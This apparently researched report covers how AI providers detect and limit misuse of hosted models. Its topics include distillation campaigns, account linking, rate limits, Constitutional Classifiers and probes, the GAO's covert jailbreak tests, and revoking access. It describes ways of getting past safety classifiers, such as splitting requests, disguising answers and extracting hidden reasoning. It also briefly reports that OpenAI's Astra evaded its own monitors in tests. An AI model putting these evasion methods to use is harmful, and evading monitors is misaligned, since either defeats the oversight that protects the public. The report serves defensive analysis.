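Anthropic described two more campaigns in its misuse report that month. In what Anthropic called the largest campaign it had seen, operators linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In the other, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported totals.

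| Campaign, as the provider reported it | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, using Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 |
| Extraction from OpenAI's models, 24–25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Fewer than 4 |
| Moonshot, passing customers' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba, using Claude | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |

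Spread over three months, the Alibaba figure comes to about 470 exchanges per account per day. The contract firm sends 300 on a working day, and the example limit allows 1,440 a day indefinitely, so that limit probably would not have caught the Alibaba traffic. A cap on tokens might have worked better if the exchanges were long, but it would also have affected honest customers who send long documents.

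### Linking the accounts

A provider that learns that one spammer owns 1,000 accounts can close them all or treat them as a single customer, which brings N in the formula back to one. The evidence that accounts belong together comes mostly from comparing them with each other.

In an example from Anthropic, a single prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning is unremarkable, but the purpose becomes much clearer when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Other evidence does not depend on the text. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, and this coordination helped expose them. Anthropic thought the accounts were dividing the work to increase speed and avoid detection.

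All of these signals can have innocent explanations, and the ones in the table are my own examples.

| Signal | How it appeared in a campaign | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | Several DeepSeek accounts paid the same way | A university pays for its laboratories' accounts with one card |
| Coordinated timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Many businesses schedule their jobs for midnight |
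| Repeated prompt | The Alibaba accounts used one fixed prompt | Thousands of people copied a template from the same tutorial |
| Shared network address | Anthropic used matching addresses in its attributions | A whole office connects through one address |
| Other request metadata | Some of it matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | An employee is trying out a rival's product privately |

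A study app could match several of these descriptions at once, since it may send the model the same instructions for every student from the same servers. Combinations of signals are still more convincing than single ones, especially if the account holders claim to be unrelated. Comparing prompts is harder under zero data retention.

Moonshot's relay is a harder case. The requests came from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, so they presumably covered all the subjects such customers ask about. Each fraudulent account sent fewer than six requests a day on average. Exame adds that some exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals and large companies, and that Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their questions were going.

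A provider can link accounts without knowing who controls them. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions, which it based on network addresses, metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

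OpenAI's investigators found related prompts from more than 15,000 users but could not tell whether a single actor was behind them all, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. They attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, and OpenAI has not said how many of the users were in that cluster.

### Limits buy time for detection

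Rate limits are more useful when the provider closes accounts quickly, because this shortens T, the time an account has to send requests. If the provider closed every account two hours after its first request, the example limit would allow each account 180 requests. A campaign of 16 million exchanges would then need about 89,000 accounts instead of 24,000.

How much that matters depends on how hard accounts are to create. If a reseller can create one in seconds with a disposable email address, 89,000 accounts may be only a nuisance. Identity checks at sign-up make replacements harder to get. Anthropic strengthened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra checks also apply to honest students and small companies.

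Some campaigns use several services, so OpenAI worked with other providers against accounts whose traffic came through those providers. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information on how to prevent distillation, even though they compete for the same customers. If one company wrongly accuses a customer, sharing the accusation can lead others to restrict that customer too.

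Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that do this without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA recommended changing responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. This may waste a distiller's time and money, because the distiller could take weeks to notice that the training data is poor. But a wrongly suspected customer might also get worse answers without knowing why, whereas customers who hit a rate limit get an error message.

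### Accusations without public records

None of the companies has published technical records that would let outsiders check these attributions. Anthropic's February post gives totals and describes what the investigators found, but it includes no logs or account records, although the company wrote that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had not offered hard evidence for its claim about people associated with Moonshot.

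Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but it was not responding to the specific claims in the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published in September. The three US agencies named six Chinese companies on 8 September: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds and distillation was a widely used, neutral technique.

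The ministry's description of the technique is hard to dispute. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a developer of the open Olmo models, calls distillation an industry standard and says that using closed APIs for it is a grey area. It also says that Elon Musk's xAI had distilled from OpenAI, and that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones. Computer Weekly points out that the American developers have themselves been widely accused of taking other people's data to train their models.

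These are good reasons not to treat distillation as a uniquely Chinese offence, but they do not excuse the companies if they used thousands of accounts under false pretences. Even then, the main accusation is breach of contract. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each concluded that the activity breached their terms of service.

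The accusers also have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that they say others are copying, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported. These interests don't make the reports false, and the fact that several companies describe similar behaviour gives them some support. But the companies share information with one another, so their reports are not fully independent. It is also unclear how much the US agencies relied on the companies' data.

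Providers have legitimate reasons to keep the full logs private, since the logs might contain innocent customers' prompts and would show distillers which habits to change. But a provider could give an independent auditor access to the records behind one attribution and then publish the auditor's conclusion, which would be far more persuasive than publishing another total.

Even if the totals were confirmed, they would not show how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. A log shows what the provider sent, but not whether the recipient trained on it, how much of it was new to the recipient's model, or whether the recipient could have obtained similar data elsewhere.

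### Why copying matters for safety

The safety argument against copying a model concerns dangerous skills. If a competitor copied only Claude's ability to summarise contracts, Anthropic would lose some business, but nobody else would have much reason to worry. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors may copy a model's core abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. A model trained on another model's answers doesn't acquire the classifiers that run on the provider's servers. It might learn some refusals if the training data contained them, but whoever trains it can leave those examples out.

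Filters offer limited protection against distillation, even if they block every request for attack code, because the distiller does not have to ask for anything harmful. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, explains that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive cybersecurity may learn skills that also work for attacks.

OpenAI tested part of this idea in an internal study by training two copies of a student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. It trained one copy on what a user normally sees (the final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning) and the other on the teacher's exact reasoning, then compared their cybersecurity skills.

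After the first round of training, in which the students learned to imitate the examples, the one that had seen the exact reasoning generally did better. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after a further round, that student was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested for its answers, and the other student did better with less.

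OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The study gives that conclusion only modest support, because the advantage from seeing the reasoning mostly disappeared after more training, and someone planning a serious attack might well pay for the extra computing. The study also compares two student models that both learned from the teacher. To measure how much cyber skill comes from distillation overall, OpenAI would need to compare them with a student that was not trained on the teacher's outputs. If the visible answers already transfer most of the skill, hiding the reasoning would not prevent most of the transfer.

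### What the companies say they have achieved

OpenAI says it takes action every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation campaigns. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the activity increased significantly over the summer. Like other counts of banned accounts, this one is a poor measure of how much misuse OpenAI prevents, because a network can replace every account it loses.

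OpenAI internally tested its protections for hidden reasoning with automated attackers that adapted to the responses they got. When trying to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer, the attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning about the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

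Rate limits become effective again when fewer attempts succeed. To collect 10,000 pieces of hidden reasoning, an attacker who succeeds 54% of the time needs about 18,500 attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker needs five million. With 4,000 accounts, that means about 1,250 requests from each instead of fewer than five, which takes longer and gives the provider much more traffic to notice. This assumes that real attackers do no better than OpenAI's automated ones, and OpenAI has not published results that show whether this is true. The test also doesn't cover attackers who copy ordinary answers, which users have to be able to see.

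Tom's Hardware reports that outside researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and recovered reasoning that the companies had meant to hide. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This independent evidence confirms that the weakness was real and that the companies blocked the methods the researchers knew, but it does not confirm the 0.2% figure.

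According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic also said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. It reported a reduction in the same range for extracted reasoning. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

These results are all self-reported, and Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects. Measured harvesting would therefore also drop if distillers switched to a method that its classifiers miss.

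Part of the drop that Anthropic measured may reflect distillers moving to another provider. IBTimes UK cites a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. The sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. None of the three companies had confirmed this, and no published records do.

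## Filters that block requests and answers

Anthropic's defences against distillation include classifiers that check exchanges in real time. Providers use similar filters for subjects where a single answer could do serious harm, such as biological weapons. Filters are needed here because a rate limit lets the first request through and an investigation usually starts after the answer has been sent.

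### Refusals in the model and filters around it

A hosted model may decline a request because its developer trained it to, or a separate classifier may stop the exchange. To change what the model declines, the developer has to train it further, test the result and replace the weights on its servers. A filter is easier to adjust, because the provider can change the score at which the classifier blocks within hours and without altering the model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after its release in June 2026, the question went to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared that week, Fable 5 answered normally, which suggests that Anthropic had already loosened the filter.

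Teaching a classifier finer distinctions takes longer because the classifier is a model that needs training. Anthropic spent several weeks that summer rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retraining it.

A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would get none of its classifiers. Without its safeguards, the model has the same hacking abilities as the restricted Mythos model, according to Understanding AI.

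### What a classifier reads

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. It can catch openly dangerous requests, but a harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. An output classifier checks the answer while the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that scores the answer after every token and stops it when the score passes a threshold. Each score predicts, from the text so far, whether the finished answer will be harmful.

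Attackers can exploit the separation between these two classifiers. If a user gets the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, the answer may read like a cake recipe. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it is more likely to detect the code.

A probe works on the model's internal numbers instead of the text. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which the computer normally discards after use. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

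p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained their probe on sums averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it.

Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier, roughly 21,000 times as many. But only the company that runs the model can use a probe, because customers such as the contract-summary firm don't receive the activations. The firm could still put its own text filter around the API.

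### After a filter reacts

The simplest response is to block the request before the model answers. If the output classifier flags an answer partway through, the provider can stop it, but the user has already seen the beginning. The stop can also come late, as in one of Anthropic's tests, where a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

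A provider can also pass the request to a weaker model. In Claude's apps this happens automatically, and a notice shows which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. API customers have to set it up themselves. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since a toxicologist whose question triggers the filter still gets an answer. It is safe only as long as the weaker model is less capable in that field, and Anthropic will have to keep checking this as it replaces its older models.

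Two milder responses let the original model continue. If a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation. Anthropic can also flag the conversation for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June 2026, in which Claude rates a conversation's safety right after answering. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both systems missed.

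At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also tried having the model give worse answers, without any visible sign, to requests that seemed aimed at building advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible filter more narrowly, with very few false alarms.

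But a user who unknowingly receives a deliberately worse answer has no reason to appeal, and a researcher testing the model would measure the degraded answers instead of its normal performance. After protests, Anthropic made the filter visible within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The argument about probing is still a good one, and Anthropic now partly addresses it by charging for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those stopped by the biology filter. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but honest users can also be charged when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

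### From GPT-3's filter to Constitutional Classifiers

OpenAI gave GPT-3 developers a free content filter when providers worried mostly about offensive text. By March 2022 it had also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, which it also used to clean training data. It reported that reliably classifying individual outputs was difficult. Text about weapons is even harder to classify, because a paragraph of chemistry has the same tone whether it helps a student or someone planning a poisoning.

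Anthropic bases its Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, on a list of plain-language rules that it calls a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model writes thousands of prompts and answers that fit each rule. Software then translates and paraphrases them and applies known evasion methods, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

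The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get around a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs reliable, detailed help with most of them.

They ran two tests. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, counting all of their reports together.

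This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. For the second test, Anthropic built more selective classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, and tested them with automated attacks instead of human attackers. On thousands of jailbreak attempts using methods left out of the training data, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% with only its trained refusals. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

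People attacked the impractical filter for 3,000 hours and failed. The practical one passed only automated tests, which can vary known methods but are less likely to produce a new one. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the discovery presumably came from the public demonstration or a later programme.

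### A cheaper system

By January 2026 Anthropic had found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a request into pieces inside a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer. Both methods made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. This drop in ability gives some extra protection, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

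They compared four systems by how many high-risk weaknesses people found in each. A weakness was high-risk if a single method got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Weaknesses found | Attack queries | Cost relative to the first system | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
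| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7%. Most of the reduction comes from running the larger classifier rarely.

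The reduction in computation is convincing, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the last system were as weak as the first, testers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and would have roughly a 12% chance of finding no more than one. This calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, but they may not be, because testers can build on each other's ideas. The last system's result is also too close to the exchange classifier's to show which is more robust. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

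Anthropic's newer filter had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older design. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it compares the 0.05% with an earlier figure of 0.38%, which came from a small sample and a filter with different rules. It measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic, in a trial where the filter scored requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking them.

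### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and blocks 99,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

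In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

When h is 0.00001, as in the example, the false alarms dominate unless f is extremely small.

A second check that looks only at flagged requests can help. The second row of the table shows the result if this check confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The third row keeps the same second check but uses a much looser first filter, which catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones.

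| Arrangement | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| The same filter, then a second check | About 903 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| A looser filter, then the same second check | About 941 | About 50,000 | 1.8% |

With the second check, the provider blocks 99% fewer harmless requests but misses about 97 harmful ones instead of 50. If people spent five minutes reviewing each flag, the second check would cut their work from about 8,400 hours to about 160. The looser first filter reduces the misses from about 97 to about 59, but it brings back half of the false alarms. Anthropic's latest design resembles this third arrangement, since it escalates 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%.

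This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the word "toxin" misleads both, the second will repeat the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

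Test results can be misleading. On synthetic conversations, a nuclear weapons classifier described by Anthropic caught 94.8% of harmful queries with no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test queries were harmful, a far higher share than any provider would see in practice. Finding no false positives is also limited evidence unless the test is large. A filter needs to pass about 3,000 harmless queries without an error to provide good evidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and even a rate of 0.1% gives the provider in the example 99,999 mistakes.

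### Using an account's history

The calculation changes if the provider knows something about the sender. If 1% of 10,000 requests from accounts that have already broken the rules are harmful, the original filter would catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests and flag about 10 harmless ones, so about nine flags in ten would be correct. The provider could then use a stricter filter for these accounts, because a few hundred extra false alarms would affect only a small group.

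GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitoring systems use more context for those accounts, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained the model itself so that its refusal boundary can move for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can therefore treat two accounts differently without keeping two versions of the weights.

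Anthropic may similarly make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, then remove the extra sensitivity after a period with few or no violations. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company is working to reduce false alarms by considering "a range of account trust signals". Verified users can have looser filters on the same principle.

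False alarms can reinforce themselves. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions trigger several may get a stricter filter, which then flags more of her questions. Anthropic's time limit reduces this problem only if reviewers rule out false alarms before counting violations. OpenAI did not explain in its Astra announcements how an account becomes higher risk or returns to normal.

History also can't help a filter judge a new account, so a banned user who opens one starts with a clean record. The thief who stole the contract firm's key would benefit from the firm's years of good behaviour.

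### Current safeguards for Astra and Claude

OpenAI uses three layers against cyber misuse of Astra: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and monitoring after the fact. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations. For Astra, it worked further on the model's refusals and on handling context from several conversations.

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, with the share of requests not refused falling from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover only the model and are not comparable with the 95% for Constitutional Classifiers, which measured a model and its filters together on chemical weapons questions. OpenAI did not report in the announcement how many of the remaining 8.5% would also get past the classifiers, which is the more important number for safety.

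OpenAI also filters Astra for harmful actions that no user asked for. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and they can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, while an API task ends. OpenAI admits that Astra sometimes evaded these monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. The company expects the checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

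Anthropic's filters for Claude differ by model and by subject. "Dual-use" biology in the table means work that could serve medicine or weapons.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Passed to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Passed to Opus 5 | Passed to Opus 5 | Not passed on; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
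| Building advanced language models | May pass to an Opus model | Passed to Opus 5 | No special filter |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked, or passed to an Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a lawyer who uploads a supply agreement for a toxicology laboratory could trigger the biology filter even if the typed request doesn't mention toxins.

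Fable 5 launched with by far the broadest filters. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to switch models, and that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch rather than delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

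The new rules in August set out exceptions for harmless uses in more detail, and in Anthropic's testing they cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Users can now ask about lab results or symptoms, but Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional drug research. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests. It published no detection rate from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules reduced safety.

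The broad filter was probably justified as a temporary measure, since the people it blocked could immediately use another Claude model. But biologists who need the strongest model have now waited for months.

### The GAO's covert tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that built the filters. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested four chat services without telling their developers, and it released the results on 18 November.

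The services were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which SpaceXAI runs. According to MeriTalk, the GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators triggered safeguards in all four, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but got around them and obtained usable information from each service in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which service produced which result.

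The investigators combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to make complete plans. After consulting experts, they concluded that the plans were largely viable. One answer suggested a date on which the supposed event was not taking place, and others included inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

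Kevin Walsh of the GAO said in an interview with his own agency that the companies do not fully control their products, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The tests support his statement, because one success proves that a safeguard can fail, but they can't establish how often it fails. The GAO ran one test per service, and a method that works half the time would succeed on all four services about one time in 16. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the results captured one point in time, and that nobody should use them to rank the services.

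Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary web search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The lack of a comparison is the most serious gap in the study, since a filter prevents little if people can find the same information through a web search. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

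All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the tested models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the reviewed responses, reran them on GPT-6 Astra, and said the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The GAO did not verify this. Rerunning the same requests is also an easy test for a newer model, because a real attacker would try something else after a refusal.

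Anthropic asked the GAO in a letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, for any further detail it could share to help Anthropic reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Publishing the methods would help attackers, but the GAO could confidentially give each company the transcripts from tests of its own models.

The GAO's findings do not contradict Anthropic's results for Constitutional Classifiers, because those filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the GAO asked about conventional explosives and the power grid. A provider that builds its strongest filters for the most catastrophic weapons may have weaker filters for more common ones, and attackers are much more likely to be able to make a bomb than a pathogen.

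## Suspending users and withdrawing models

One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing had ended, when the investigator already had the answers. The suspension could block further requests from that account, but it couldn't take back those answers. Every form of revocation has this limit, whether the provider cancels one key or withdraws a model worldwide.

### Seven levels of revocation

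A provider can choose how much to cut off. The times in the table are examples from particular providers and cases, not general rules.

| What the provider revokes | What this stops | How quickly it works | How the excluded party can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API key | Requests sent with that key | Within seconds at OpenAI | With another key, including a stolen one |
| An account | All requests from that account | As soon as the provider decides to act | With a new email address and card, or a borrowed identity |
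| A linked network | Requests from every account the provider has connected | After an investigation, which may take weeks | Through accounts the provider missed, or a reseller |
| A customer organisation | All use by its staff and its products | Usually after a seven-day warning for GPT-5 | By fixing the problem, or through another company |
| A country | Open use by people and companies there | From a date the provider sets | Through a VPN, a foreign subsidiary or a reseller |
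| A function | One kind of request, for some or all users | Within hours if a filter only needs a new threshold | Through verified access, a disguised request or another model |
| A whole model | All use of that model | The same day for Claude Fable 5 | Not until the provider restores it, though other models remain |

The narrow levels do less damage to bystanders. If a thief has copied the contract firm's key, the provider can cancel that key and issue a new one, and the firm's lawyers may notice only a short interruption. Closing the firm's account would also stop the thief, but the firm would lose access too. However, cancelling a key won't stop an account owner who is misusing the model, because the owner can create another key.

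When a customer is an organisation, the provider may have to decide whether to hold it responsible for its users. Anthropic's 2026 terms for schools require both the school and its users to follow the usage policy and the list of supported regions. A pupil who breaks the policy could therefore put the school in breach of its contract, and suspending the school would affect every other pupil.

How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the provider imposes it and how long the banned person needs to return. Suppose a provider takes D days to find and ban someone, who then needs g days to get a new account. If this keeps happening, the person has access for

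D / (D + g)

of the time. With a ban after 20 days and a return after two, that is 91%. If the provider cuts D to two hours, it falls to 4%. If D stays at 20 days but an identity check makes the person wait 90 days for a new account, it falls to 18%. Fast detection and strict sign-up checks can therefore each compensate for some weakness in the other. But the formula assumes one account at a time. Someone with spare accounts, like the operator in Bangladesh who had 29, has a g close to zero and keeps almost continuous access until the provider finds the whole set.

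### The banned user's working tool

Suppose a man spends nine days using a hosted model to write a program that copies saved passwords from other people's browsers, and the provider bans him on the tenth. He can still use or sell the program, because it runs on his own computer and never contacts the model.

The banned user loses the model's help with the next version of his program. If a browser update breaks the program a month later, he has to repair it himself, open a new account or ask another model. The ban hinders him most if the program needs frequent repairs and he is a poor programmer. It has little effect if the program keeps working or he can download a model good enough to fix it. For example, Anthropic's ban did not stop the Malian surveillance platform.

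A ban works better against someone who needs the model for every step. A scammer who uses a hosted model to write every message can't send the next one after a ban unless he has another account. Because Claude carried out most of GTG-1002's attacks, a ban could interrupt a break-in before it was finished, but it could not return stolen files or close a back door the attackers had already installed.

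Closing a company's accounts also does not undo distillation. If the company has already collected a million answers from the provider's model and trained its own model on them, it keeps the answers and its model still works.

If the provider kept the text of the man's requests, it may have most of the password program's code. It can then show antivirus companies what to look for and tell the browser's developer which weakness the program uses. Unlike the ban, this could make the program useless to everyone who bought it.

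### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government cited national security authorities but that its letter gave no specific details of its concern. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus,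 identifies the Department of Commerce as the source of the restrictions.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. As Anthropic described the directive, it required the company to cut off a French engineer living in Boston but not an American visiting Paris. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

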